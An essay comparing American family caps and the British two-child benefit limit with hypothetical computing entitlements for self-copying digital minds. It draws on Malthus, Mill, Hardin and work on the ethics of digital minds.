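# Child limits in welfare systems and the entitlements of copied minds

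## Why copied minds raise an old question about benefits for additional children

A child limit on benefits stops a family's public support from rising when the family has another child. Several American states have applied such limits, called family caps. From April 2017 to April 2026, the United Kingdom restricted the child payment in its means-tested benefits to a family's first two children, with exceptions.

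Child limits in welfare systems are disputed because parents decide whether to have another child, but withholding money over that decision also leaves the child's household with less. The child needs food and housing regardless of what anyone thinks of the parents' choice. A small literature on artificial minds discusses a similar problem with copies of computer programs. If some programs had minds, and society owed each one enough computing to keep it running, every copy would add a claimant. Society would then have to pay for all of them, stop paying after some number, or control the copying.

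The comparison assumes, for argument's sake, that copied minds have moral status, meaning that they count morally in their own right and that people can wrong them.

### Minds that run on hardware

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, including both machine-learning systems and simulated brains. The easiest case to picture is the upload, a hypothetical technology described in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Technicians would scan a human brain in very fine detail, perhaps destroying it, and turn the scan into a map of neurons and connections. They would then add a theory of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a powerful computer. If all went well, the program would have the memories and personality of the person scanned.

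A copy is a running duplicate of an existing digital mind, called the original. The copy starts with the original's memories and character, but the two have separate experiences from then on. A lineage is an original and all its descendants, including copies of copies.

A mind saved on a disk needs only storage, but it does not think unless it is running on processors, which need electricity. Caviola and Saad's report includes an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and assumes that a digital mind would need roughly as much. Running a second copy takes about as much computing again. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that two runs of the same program also produce twice as much conscious experience as one.

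A right to computing resources would oblige society to give a digital mind enough processor time, memory and electricity to keep running, or the money to rent them. A per-head guarantee would promise a fixed amount to every mind that exists. This would be more expensive than the rights people usually propose for digital minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues mainly for negative rights, which require others not to interfere, such as the rights to hold property, make contracts and sue. Those rights alone would let a mind own a server without obliging anyone to provide one.

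The guarantee would also have to specify how fast an upload should run. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain lives through about 17 minutes every second. The same upload could presumably run slowly on much less hardware and live through less in a year. The human body sets a rough minimum for food, but nothing comparable sets a minimum for computing, short of switching the mind off.

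### The clan that cannot pay its rent

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a population of uploads in which one wants as large a clan as possible. No one restricts its reproduction, so it copies itself as quickly as it can, onto the computer it already occupies or onto other hardware it owns or rents. The copies are identical to it, so they share its wish and immediately begin copying themselves too. If hardware is not scarce, the population could double in minutes or hours. Soon the clan members cannot pay for electricity or for the processing and storage they rent to stay alive. A welfare system might then provide the bare necessities. But if the clan still grows faster than the economy, resources will run out, and the uploads will either die or lose some of their ability to reproduce.

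Two widely accepted norms can conflict here. The first is reproductive freedom, which lets each individual or couple decide whether to have children and how many. The second, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky find at least in rich and middle-income countries, requires society to meet the basic needs of children whose parents cannot or will not do so. People can hold both norms without much strain as long as they reproduce slowly and most parents pay most of the cost of raising their children. When there is strain, one way a government can respond is with a child limit, which reduces the public duty and leaves the freedom unchanged.

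One such upload is enough to start the process, because a lineage determined to copy itself soon outnumbers the others. But this account depends on somebody supplying hardware to minds that cannot pay for it. If hardware owners required rent in advance, the clan would stop growing much earlier. The exception is when copies share the original's own machine, because they can then make themselves poor by dividing its capacity, without anyone else's permission.

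Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that norms like these rest on facts about human life that people rarely notice, and that the norms may need revision when those facts change. They do not say which norm should give way. Bostrom and Shulman go further and say that a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction in the short run.

### Creator, newcomer and payer

Both cases involve the same three roles. The creator is whoever decides to bring a new mind into existence, whether a parent, an original that copies itself, or a company. The newcomer is the child or copy who may need support. The provider is the public, which funds that support through taxes or supplies computing directly. Under a child limit, the provider refuses support because of something the creator did, and the newcomer's needs go unmet.

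Being a copy does not by itself weaken the newcomer's claim. Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend the principle that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. How the newcomer was created can still affect who owes it what. Parents have special duties to their children, and the creators of a digital mind may have special duties to it. Bostrom and Shulman count as creators both the original developer and "whoever may cause a particular instance to come into existence", so one copy could have two creators. They hold that society is also obliged to consider its welfare.

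The analogy between copying a mind and having a child is loose in several ways, most obviously in speed. A pregnancy lasts nine months and a child takes fifteen to twenty years to grow up, which gives a welfare system plenty of warning. Making a copy takes only as long as duplicating the software.

Copying also looks more deliberate than having children. Many pregnancies are accidents, whereas somebody ordinarily has to start a copy, which would seem to strengthen the case for making the creator pay. But a company might start a thousand instances on purpose without believing that any of them is a mind. Caviola and Saad asked respondents what share of digital minds humans would create with the intention of creating digital minds. The median answer was 37 percent, with answers clustered near none, near all and, to a lesser extent, near half. Bostrom and Shulman also raise the possibility of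 people copying a mind against its will, in which case the creator is whoever stole the copy, and it would be odd to charge the original mind.

A copy is mature from the start, needs no upbringing and can look for work immediately, so it is more reasonable to expect a copy to support itself than to expect this of an infant. But children grow up, while a copy that cannot support itself needs hardware for as long as it runs, so a promise to support it has no natural end date.

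A copy also starts with the original's memories, skills and wishes, which a human child does not inherit in this way. The clan grows because copies share the original's wishes. More strangely, a copy may remember choosing to make copies and accepting whatever rules applied to them.

The creator may also be a company. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected companies to produce most digital minds in the first decade (the median estimate was 65 percent, against 15 percent for governments). Bostrom and Shulman note that profit-oriented firms and states may lack the instincts and sympathies that lead most parents to look after their children. Unlike a family on benefits, a large firm can often afford the cost of what it creates. The child limit concerns poor households, so it is a much better precedent for an upload that copies itself than for a firm.

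Another difference is that officials can count children, but it is less clear how to count digital minds. Caviola and Saad considered telling their respondents how to count them but left the matter open, partly because they struggled to find a suitable criterion. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, gives the example of one model on one cluster of chips that holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. A limit of two would affect this system only if it counted as a hundred minds rather than one.

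### The law, and the dispute about present systems

No law grants computing entitlements to AI systems. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (Rost, The Regulatory Review, 2026) counted at least nine US state legislatures that had introduced or enacted laws declaring that AI systems cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. An Ohio bill would go beyond denying personhood and prohibit AI systems from owning property, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). A digital mind in Ohio could then not own the computer it ran on, even if it had earned enough to buy it. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported a similar proposal in September.

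Whether any present AI system has moral status is disputed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that people widely agreed the AI systems of their day had none. That agreement has since weakened, though most specialists remain doubtful. Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, reports that Butlin and colleagues checked AI systems against six scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidates. He also notes a minority view that some language agents may already meet the conditions of one leading theory, which holds that consciousness arises when specialised parts of a system share information through a common workspace. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the rival theories into a single probabilistic assessment. The evidence weighed against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not conclusively, and strongly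 supported it in chickens.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a survey of researchers by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, in which 6 percent of respondents said that some current AI systems are conscious and 39 percent said that some future ones will be. The AI developer Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain".

### When digital minds might arrive, and how many

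Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent chance that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that one would exist was 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

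The answers about growth bear more directly on entitlements. Caviola and Saad asked how long it would take, after the first digital mind, for all digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare (for being better or worse off) as a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, which favours fast growth. A minority expected far slower growth or none, and the mean for a billion humans was about 89 years even excluding those who answered "never". Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contained too many people who find digital minds likely or important. The figures give an order of magnitude at best, and even that is uncertain.

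Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated the number of individuals using a looser definition based on observable traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality. He left open whether the systems have experiences. He concluded that there could be hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though these figures are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

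Shiller expects demand to limit the number of digital minds more than computing does, since companies will run as many as their customers want. That forecast concerns minds that people make for their own purposes, whereas the clan in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scenario has no customers and grows because its members want it to. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought that digital minds allowed to replicate themselves would probably multiply very quickly, so the number of future claimants may depend heavily on who can make copies.

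## How the American and British limits worked and what became of them

American states paid nothing extra for a child conceived or born while the family was already receiving cash aid. The British government paid nothing extra for a third child, even if the parents had never claimed a benefit before the birth. Two families with the same income and number of children could therefore fare differently under the two rules. Anyone drafting a limit for copied minds would also have to choose between a rule based on timing and one based on number.

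### Cash aid that rose with each child

Federal support for poor American families began in 1935 with Aid to Dependent Children, later renamed Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). States ran the programme and set the payments, and the federal government covered part of the cost. Lower-Basch (2026), in *Thirty Years of Temporary Assistance for Needy Families*, reports that the federal contribution was originally a third of what a state paid, up to $6 a month for the first child and $4 for each additional child. By the 1990s the federal contribution had no upper limit. When a family on AFDC had a baby, its grant rose, and state and federal taxpayers shared the cost of the increase.

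New Jersey was the first state to break this link, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Repealing TANF Family Caps Webinar* (2017). Its 1992 law withheld the increase for a child conceived while the family was on AFDC. Because AFDC gave eligible people a legal entitlement, a state needed a waiver, meaning federal permission to depart from the programme's rules. Waivers multiplied under the first President Bush and President Clinton, and states used them to impose time limits and stricter work requirements as well as family caps.

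House Republicans included a national rule in their 1994 manifesto, the Contract With America, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research institute. The Congressional Research Service's *PRWORA at 30* (2026) records that the House and Senate bills of the period differed over the idea. The law that Clinton signed in August 1996 replaced AFDC with grants to states, named Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF). It neither required nor prohibited family caps, and states no longer needed permission to adopt one. Twenty-two states eventually did.

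The 1996 law also changed who gained when a state withheld money. Under AFDC, the federal government took part of any saving. TANF gives each state a fixed sum, and Lower-Basch points out that a state can spend any savings from cash aid on a wide range of other programmes. This gave states a stronger financial reason to refuse an increase. But lack of money is a poor explanation for some of the remaining caps. Tennessee still has one, and in 2024 the state held about $675 million in unspent TANF funds, roughly three and a half times its annual federal grant.

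### One more child in Mississippi

Mississippi has a family cap and an unusually simple scale of payments. The *Mississippi Administrative Code* sets the monthly grant at $200 for the first person in a family, $36 for the second and $24 for each additional person. A mother with two children therefore receives $260. If she has a third child, the ordinary scale would give her $284, but under the cap the family of four still receives the $260 grant for three people.

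Whether the cap applies depends on when she conceived. State of Mississippi's *Miss. Code Ann. § 43-17-5* (2018) restricts aid to children "existing or conceived at the time the caretaker relative initially applies" and qualifies. Consider three mothers who each end up with three children:

- Anna already has three children when she first applies. She receives $284.
- Beth has two children and is pregnant when she applies. Her grant rises to $284 after the birth.
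- Carol has two children when she applies and conceives three months later. She stays at $260.

The three households are the same size and may have the same needs. Carol receives less because she was already on aid when she conceived. The statute also allows aid for a child born after the family has gone twelve consecutive months without benefits, and the state can waive the restriction.

A family cap applies only to cash. Food stamps, which the federal government funds separately, rise with household size, and a poor child can usually get public health insurance even if the cash grant doesn't rise. The amount withheld varies by state. In California it was about $130 a month, according to CLASP's *Beyond the 'Welfare Queen'*, more than five times the amount in Mississippi.

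The equivalent of Mississippi's rule for copied minds would pay for every copy that existed when the original first claimed support and for none made afterwards. An upload could easily exploit this by making a thousand copies in an afternoon and applying that evening, whereas a couple who wanted to have all their children before applying would need years and would have to feed them in the meantime. A rule based on timing would therefore need a further test, such as a minimum period during which the lineage had supported itself.

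### Partial payments, vouchers and flat grants

Some states withhold only part of the increase. Florida pays half the normal amount for the first child born while a family is on aid and nothing for later ones, according to *A 50-State Comparison of Restrictions on TANF Access* (2024) from the National Center for Children in Poverty (NCCP), an American research centre. Connecticut also makes a partial payment.

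Oklahoma and South Carolina have at times replaced the cash increase with vouchers for things the child needed. A voucher provides something for the child without giving the parent extra cash, although a family that no longer has to buy nappies can spend that money on something else. This approach might suit computing, because the owner of a data centre can reserve processor time for one program and block others from using it. A copy could then run without the original gaining any processor time by making it.

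A state can also produce the effect of a cap without a rule about births. Wisconsin has long paid participants in its main cash programme a flat monthly sum regardless of family size, so a new baby adds nothing to the payment. NCCP nonetheless counts it among the states without a family cap. The equivalent for digital minds would be a lineage share, a rule that gives an original and all its copies one fixed entitlement to divide among themselves. Officials would not have to decide how many minds a system contained, but they would still have to establish which copies belonged to which lineage.

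States also exempted some births, mostly based on how much choice the parent had. Tennessee may exempt a child conceived through rape or incest and the first child of a minor already in the assisted household. Arizona may also exempt a minor's first child, and North Carolina exempts adopted children. California exempted children conceived through rape or incest, or despite sterilisation, an intrauterine device or a contraceptive implant, but not those conceived because a condom or pill failed. Condoms and pills depend on the user, and officials could hardly have checked whether a woman had used them properly. A mother seeking an exemption for contraceptive failure therefore had to disclose her contraceptive history to a welfare office.

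### The repeals, and the states that still have a cap

Maryland was the first state to repeal its cap, in 2002. Illinois, Minnesota, Nebraska, Oklahoma and Wyoming followed over the next several years, and California became the seventh in 2016. Governor Jerry Brown of California, who had opposed repeal, signed a budget that provided $220 million a year for about 130,000 children, as PBS's *Growing number of states repeal family welfare caps* reported. That is about $1,700 a year for each child, or $141 a month.

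New Jersey, the first state to adopt a cap, took longer to abolish it. Governor Chris Christie vetoed two attempts at repeal. The state then suspended the cap in its budgets for 2019 and 2020, and Governor Phil Murphy signed a permanent repeal in September 2020. Massachusetts had repealed its cap in 2019, when the legislature overrode a veto by Governor Charlie Baker. According to CBPP, the caps denied aid to 20,000 children in New Jersey and 8,700 in Massachusetts before repeal.

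When Massachusetts acted, Stateline, an American news service covering state policy, listed nine states that had repealed their caps and thirteen that had not. Delaware, Georgia, Indiana, North Dakota and Virginia have since dropped theirs, which leaves eight states with caps, including the two that pay part of the increase.

More recent documents confirm that at least four of the eight states still have caps. NCCP's *TANF State Profile Summary 2025/2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee enforces one, and NCCP profiles from the same series report the same for Arkansas and Mississippi. The Arizona Department of Economic Security's *State of Arizona TANF State Plan* (2026), a draft for the period from 1 October 2026, still has a section on the "Family Benefit Cap". The table relies on the November 2024 comparison for the other four states, whose rules may have changed since.

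| State | Cash increase for a child born while the family is on aid | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | None, with a possible exception for a minor's first child | Arizona Department of Economic Security, draft for October 2026 |
| Arkansas | None | NCCP, 2025/26 |
| Connecticut | Partial | NCCP, November 2024 |
| Florida | Half for the first such child, none for later ones | NCCP, November 2024 |
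| Mississippi | None, unless conceived before the first application; some exceptions | NCCP, 2025/26 |
| North Carolina | None, except for adopted children | NCCP, November 2024 |
| South Carolina | None, with some exceptions | NCCP, November 2024 |
| Tennessee | None, with possible exceptions for rape, incest and a minor's first child | NCCP, 2025/26 |

Other counts differ slightly. CBPP's *Reproductive Justice and TANF* named seven states in December 2023, leaving out Connecticut. NCCP's Tennessee profile refers to thirteen repeals, while the lists above imply fourteen.

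The surviving caps apply to far fewer families than they once did because cash aid has shrunk. According to the Congressional Research Service, the number of American families receiving cash aid peaked at 5.1 million in March 1994 and had fallen below 924,000 by December 2025. Mississippi had 1,303 families on TANF in 2025.

### The British limit on a third child

The British limit covered many more families and withheld far more money from each. George Osborne, then the Conservative chancellor, announced it in his July 2015 budget, and Parliament enacted it in the Welfare Reform and Work Act 2016. It restricted the child payments in Child Tax Credit, which has since closed, and in Universal Credit, a monthly payment to working-age people on low incomes, whether or not they have a job.

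A Universal Credit award starts with a standard allowance for the adults, adds sums for housing, children and other needs, and then subtracts part of the family's earnings. The sum for a child is called the child element. From 6 April 2017, a family received it only for its first and second child unless an exception applied, according to the Department for Work and Pensions memo *03-26* (2026).

In 2025/26, the last full year of the limit, the child element was £292.81 a month for a child born after the cut-off. A couple whose three children were born in 2018, 2020 and 2022 received two elements, or £585.62. Without the limit they would have received £878.43. The limit therefore reduced their support by up to £292.81 a month, or about £3,500 a year. When the limit began, the maximum loss was £2,780 a year.

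The limit did not affect Child Benefit, a separate payment that most families with children can claim. In 2025/26 this was worth £17.25 a week, or about £75 a month, for each child after the first. A family on Universal Credit therefore received about £75 a month for a third child instead of about £368, so the limit withheld roughly four-fifths of the money. If the third child was disabled, the family still received Universal Credit's extra amount for a disabled child, though not the ordinary child element. Help with childcare costs also continued.

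Children born before 6 April 2017 were largely exempt from the rule. A family with three children born before that date kept all three payments, and the limit could apply only if another child was born later. The government had planned to remove this protection from families making new claims for Universal Credit but abandoned the plan in January 2019, shortly before the change was due.

The 21 months between the announcement and the cut-off were more than twice the length of a pregnancy, so nobody who had conceived a child before the announcement lost support for that child because it was born after the cut-off. Giving notice is much harder with copies. If a government announced that it would stop paying for new copies in 21 months, every original that wanted more would have an incentive to make them immediately. A cut-off without notice would prevent the rush, but it would also catch originals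 that had made copies an hour earlier, expecting the public to support them.

### Exceptions for children the parents had not chosen

Regulations made under the 2016 Act listed the exceptions, including one for multiple births that took a family over the limit. A family with one child that then had twins received the child element for all three, while a family with two children that then had twins received it for only one of the twins. These rules make sense if the limit is on decisions to have a child. Parents who had twins after their second child had decided on one more pregnancy, so they lost one payment, and the public paid for the additional baby because it was a matter of luck.

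Another exception covered non-consensual conception. A mother could claim it if the child was conceived through rape, or if the father was controlling or coercing her around the time of conception, provided she was not living with him when she claimed. Officials accepted a criminal conviction, an award of criminal injuries compensation, or confirmation from a professional such as a doctor or social worker. Many women objected to having to disclose a rape to receive a benefit, and critics called the provision the "rape clause".

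Choice explains the exceptions for adoption and kinship care less neatly. Adoption is a very deliberate way to become a parent, but the government exempted most children adopted from local authority care. It also exempted children who lived with relatives or friends and would probably have gone into care otherwise. These adults had chosen to look after an existing child rather than have a new one, and they saved the public the cost of a foster placement. A related exception covered a baby whose own parent was a child under 16 in the household, so that a grandmother did not lose support because of her daughter's pregnancy.

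At first, the last group of protections could fail because of the order in which children arrived. A couple who adopted a child and then had two of their own received no support for the youngest, because the adopted child counted toward the limit of two, while a couple who had their own two first and then adopted received support for all three. In November 2018, new regulations ended this difference by excluding adopted children and those in kinship care from the count.

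Many other unplanned events had no exception. A couple whose contraception failed lost the payment. Two parents with two children each could lose support for some of them by moving in together, even though neither had exceeded the limit before. The exceptions also depended only on how a child had entered the family, so they did not cover later changes in the parents' circumstances. If a couple had three children while both were earning good salaries, and one parent later died or lost a job, the limit still applied when the family first claimed Universal Credit.

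The UK government's press release *Two-child limit scrapped* (2026) states that nearly half of the affected households had not been on Universal Credit when any of their children were born. Mississippi's rule would have protected a family that first claimed after all its children were born. The American family cap is therefore better targeted than the British limit at the choice to have a child while on benefits, although it denies a family already on aid any increase, even for its first additional child.

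Most of the British exceptions have counterparts among digital minds. An original whose files someone stole and copied would resemble a mother claiming non-consensual conception, and would have similar trouble proving it. A mind that took in an abandoned copy would resemble a kinship carer. But the exception for multiple births would fail badly. It works because parents very rarely control whether they have twins, whereas an original can start a thousand copies with one command. If officials treated those copies as a single birth, the state would deny support for one and pay for the other 999.

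### The overall benefit cap

The two-child limit is easy to confuse with Britain's overall benefit cap, especially since newspapers often called the limit the "two-child benefit cap". The overall cap, introduced in 2013, caps the total a household can receive from most working-age benefits, including Universal Credit and Child Benefit. Since April 2023 the maximum for couples and single parents has been £22,020 a year outside London and £25,323 in London. Households that earn more than a modest amount are exempt, as are many that receive disability or carers' benefits.

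The number of children affects whether a family reaches this ceiling only because each child adds to the total, so a family with one child and high rent can reach it, while a family with five children and low rent may not. The ceiling still applies after the repeal of the two-child limit, so families already at the ceiling gain nothing from the repeal, and families just below it gain only part of the extra benefit. Suppose a couple outside London who are subject to the cap were receiving £1,700 a month in benefits. The repeal entitles them to about £300 a month for their third child, but they receive only £135 of it because the ceiling is £1,835 a month.

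### The repeal of 2026

The Labour government elected in July 2024 at first kept the limit, and that month the party suspended seven of its MPs for voting to end it. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, then announced the limit's repeal in her November 2025 budget, and the *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 18 March 2026.

The Act applies to monthly assessment periods that begin on or after 6 April 2026. Universal Credit claimants have different monthly start dates, so a family whose period began on 5 April had to wait until its next period began on 5 May. Families already on Universal Credit did not have to apply for the increase. Families received no compensation for the previous nine years, and DWP officials must still apply the limit when they decide what a family was owed for an earlier period.

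According to the UK government, the change could help up to 1.5 million children in Great Britain, and about 60 percent of the affected households have a working parent. Ministers estimate that it will lift 450,000 children out of poverty by the final year of the current Parliament.

Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, has said that her party would reinstate the limit. Her government would need a new Act, because Parliament repealed both the limit and the power to make exceptions to it. Ministers would have to decide again which children to exempt, and whether to protect those born while the limit was not in force.

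## The case for a cap: creators should support those they create

People who defend child limits argue that whoever decided to have a child should bear the cost. They rarely claim that a third child needs less than a second. Their argument about responsibility is much older than the family cap, and its first well-known advocate went further than any government that later adopted one.

### Malthus's notice to future parents

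Since the reign of Elizabeth I, English parishes had taxed local property to support the destitute. Thomas Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, argued that this relief encouraged people to marry without the means to raise a family. From the 1803 edition onward, he proposed ending it gradually. Under his plan, Parliament would pass a law that no child of a marriage made more than a year after the law, and no illegitimate child born more than two years after it, could ever claim parish relief. Children of earlier marriages would still be entitled to relief, even if they were born decades later.

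The fairness of the plan depended on the warning, because a man who ignored a clear warning could blame only himself. Malthus wanted clergymen to read a short address to couples before their wedding, explaining that parents had a duty to support their own children. A man with no prospect of feeding a family would still be free to marry. Malthus thought this immoral, but he did not want the state to prevent or punish it, because poverty would be punishment enough.

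The British government gave a similar reason for protecting existing children from the two-child limit. HM Treasury's *Summer Budget 2015* (2015) promised that parents who already had larger families, and had planned around the old rules, would not lose out.

Malthus also considered a ceiling on total spending, which others had proposed, and rejected it. If parishes turned people away once the money ran out, those people would reasonably ask why others in the same position had received help. If parishes instead divided the money among everyone in need, people who had done nothing wrong would see their relief shrink as numbers grew. A lineage share works like the second version, on a smaller scale. An original has less reason to object to it than a pauper whose relief shrinks because the neighbours had children, since the original's own copying shrinks the share. The copies, however, are in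 much the same position as the pauper.

Malthus's plan was much harsher than a modern cap. It applied to first children as well as third ones, and it withdrew all parish relief, leaving families to private charity. He accepted that innocent children would suffer, arguing that children always gain or lose by their parents' conduct and that fear for their children restrains even people who care little about their own future. He also wrote that an abandoned infant was of little value to society because others would soon take its place. A modern case for a cap cannot rely on that claim, especially if it assumes that every newcomer counts morally.

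### Mill, Hardin and the open-ended promise

John Stuart Mill argued in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that nobody is responsible for having been born, so people with more than enough should make any financial sacrifice needed to secure enough for everyone who already exists. But he objected to extending that promise to everyone whom the living or their descendants might decide to create. He was willing to grant that everyone has a right to live, but denied that anyone has a right "to bring creatures into life, to be supported by other people".

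Part of Mill's reasoning was that a population with guaranteed support would grow as fast as it could, while each additional worker would add less to output than the one before. Taxes would rise until they absorbed the whole surplus and taxpayers were as poor as the people they supported. Deaths or a sudden fall in births would then stop the growth. This has not happened to human populations with welfare states. British women have averaged fewer than two children each since the mid-1970s, and poor families have had public support throughout that time. Mill's assumption that a supported population grows as fast as it can fits the self-copying clan better than it fits people.

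The distinction between existing and future people is harder to apply than it looks. A child born next year will be no more responsible for its birth than anyone alive today, and once born it will belong to the group for whom Mill thought no sacrifice too great. Mill held that a state could feed everyone if it also controlled births, for example by restricting marriage or severely penalising people who had children they could not support. A state that left births free would have to leave parents to feed their children, and he thought only a society without moral feeling for those children would choose this.

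Mill also believed that relief could be safe if it came with conditions that recipients disliked, such as limits on their freedom. For copies, the equivalent might be a guarantee to keep them running, but only slowly and with few privileges. Mill therefore supplied the best-known premise of the case for a cap but did not accept its conclusion.

Garrett Hardin, an American ecologist, gave the argument its modern form in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought welfare states had created a similar problem. If each family lived entirely on its own resources, the number of its children would not concern the public. But when everyone born has an equal claim on common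 resources, the public must help support however many children parents decide to have.

Suppose that making a copy is worth *b* a year to its creator, that supporting the copy costs *c* a year, and that *n* taxpayers, including the creator, share the cost equally. Under a per-head guarantee, the creator gains from making the copy whenever *b* is greater than *c/n*. If the copy costs £1,000 a year and there are a million taxpayers, the creator's share is a tenth of a penny. A creator who had to pay the whole cost would gain only if *b* were greater than *c*, or £1,000. The case for a cap depends on it making creators bear the whole cost.

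Hardin wanted society to agree on compulsory limits to breeding, so, like Mill, he was not advocating benefit caps. He did not trust appeals to conscience, because people who ignored them would have more children than people who listened. This worry is greater with copies, because they start with exactly the same wishes as the original.

### The same choices as working families

Modern governments have emphasized fairness more than overpopulation. In the 2015 budget, the Treasury argued that parents receiving tax credits should have to make "the same financial choices" about having another child as parents living entirely on their earnings. Its example was an out-of-work family with five children, which could claim more than £14,000 a year in tax credits on top of Child Benefit. George Osborne said in his budget speech (reprinted in New Statesman, 2015) that Britain had 1 percent of the world's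 population and 7 percent of its welfare spending, and that this was unfair to taxpayers. The Independent's *Budget 2015* (2015) reported that Treasury officials denied he was telling parents how many children to have. Like Malthus, they wanted to leave parents free to decide while reducing the public's contribution to the cost.

HM Treasury and the Department for Work and Pensions set out the reasoning more fully when they extended the limit to Northern Ireland. Their *Impact Assessment Universal Credit, changes to Child Element and Family Element* (2016) argued that because benefits rose automatically with family size, parents who received them did not have to ask whether they could afford another child. Families who did not qualify still had to ask, and also paid taxes towards other people's children. The assessment described the losses from the limit as "notional", because nobody's existing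 payment would fall. That is correct for a household, but when a family of four has another child, the same payment has to support five people, which leaves a fifth less for each.

Chris Christie made the equal-treatment argument when he vetoed the repeal of New Jersey's family cap in 2016. As PBS reported, he said the cap treated welfare recipients like other residents, "who do not automatically receive higher incomes following the birth of a child". At the time, the state paid $322 a month to a family of two and $424 to a family of three, but a mother who had her second child while on aid still received $322.

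Governments also wanted to save money. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, expected the two-child limit to save £315 million in 2017/18 and £1,365 million in 2020/21 (*Economic and fiscal outlook*, 2015). But any cut to benefits saves money, so a government needs an argument about responsibility to justify taking the savings from families with a new child in particular.

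### From responsibility to a cap

The argument has four premises:

1. Creating a new mind is a choice.
2. Whoever makes that choice is responsible for its foreseeable costs.
3. The people who would otherwise pay did not agree to those costs.
4. Withholding additional public support returns the costs to whoever made the choice.

If all four claims are true, the public may refuse to pay more when a newcomer arrives. The claims about choice, responsibility and consent are reasons for the creator to pay. The last claim is needed to justify a cap, because withholding support would achieve little if somebody else ended up paying instead.

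Some parents did not choose to have another child, because contraception sometimes fails. PBS described a young Californian who became pregnant at 18 and begged her doctor to sterilise her so that she would not lose benefits by having another child. He refused because of her age. Her birth control later failed, and her son received nothing under the state's cap. Even if she knowingly took a risk, since no ordinary method of contraception is perfect, people also take risks when they drive or choose a dangerous trade, and a welfare system still helps them if they are injured. Defenders of the cap need a further reason to treat an accidental pregnancy differently.

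Parents also need to know about the rule before they can take it into account. Malthus wanted clergymen to read out the warning for this reason. Vivian Thorp, a single mother in California, was shocked to find that the state would pay nothing more for two daughters born while she was on aid. Governments can address this problem by giving better notice, so the problem counts against particular caps more than against caps in general.

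**Foreseeable costs.** A couple with two good salaries may reasonably decide they can afford a third child. If they claimed benefits only after one of them lost a job, the British limit still applied to them, even though they had done what the Treasury asked. A family cap would mostly have spared them. New Jersey also exempted children born within ten months of the parents' application, according to the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ A33*, and this covered most pregnancies that began before the family asked for help.

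The argument from responsibility also gives no reason to pay for two children and then stop, because parents choose to have their first child as much as their third, and both cost money. Malthus accepted this and would have paid for none. The arrangement in his own time was closer to the opposite of a two-child limit. *Malthus and the poor law* quotes him observing that country parishes were in effect supporting labourers' children "beyond a certain number". A modern government can say that the public is willing to share the cost of a family of ordinary size and expects parents to pay for anything beyond that. This is reasonable, but it rests on a view about how much the public should contribute, and a government could as easily set the number at one or four.

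Many of the parents who lost money under the British limit were paying tax themselves. According to Child Poverty Action Group's *Has the two-child limit affected how many children families have*, 56 percent of affected parents were in work, so the contrast between people on benefits and people who support themselves through work fits fewer than half of them. The government's case is stronger if it compares families who receive means-tested support with families who earn too much to qualify. Neither group received a child element for a third child, and both received Child Benefit for that child unless a parent earned enough to lose it through a tax charge. On this comparison, the limit did equalise what the state added for a third child, although higher-income families could absorb the remaining cost much more easily.

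Christie's comparison is weaker because many American workers do receive more money through the tax system when they have a child. In *Governor Christie* (2015), a press release from the New Jersey Governor's Office, he asked the legislature to increase the state's Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements low wages. New Jersey calculates its credit as a percentage of the federal one, which rises with the number of children, up to three. A low-paid worker's after-tax income can therefore rise after a birth even if the wage stays the same. New Jersey also exempted some families with a working parent from its cap, which reduced the difference between low-paid workers on aid and those not on aid.

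The claim that taxpayers did not agree to the costs also needs qualifying. Taxpayers accept a system that elected governments can change, rather than agreeing to each item of public spending, and for decades those governments promised support for each child. Taxpayers also benefit, because most children grow up to work and pay taxes, which will help fund pensions for people who never contributed to raising them. Taxpayers can still object to an unlimited promise, but that objection is harder to sustain against a modest payment for a third child.

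**Returning the cost.** Thorp's grant of $520 a month was not enough for three children, and she began stealing food and nappies. Shops therefore bore some of the cost that California refused to pay, and her daughters bore much of the rest. Parents who can will often go without things to protect a new child, and then they do bear the cost themselves. But parents and children live on the same budget, so a state cannot cut only the parents' share.

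### The same argument applied to copies

The claim about choice fits copying better than childbirth, because somebody usually has to start a copy on purpose. The nearest equivalent to contraceptive failure might be software that starts new instances automatically when demand rises. An original could set up such a system to handle its work and find that it had created forty minds overnight. But a maximum set beforehand would prevent this much more reliably than a condom prevents pregnancy, so it would be reasonable to expect the original to set one.

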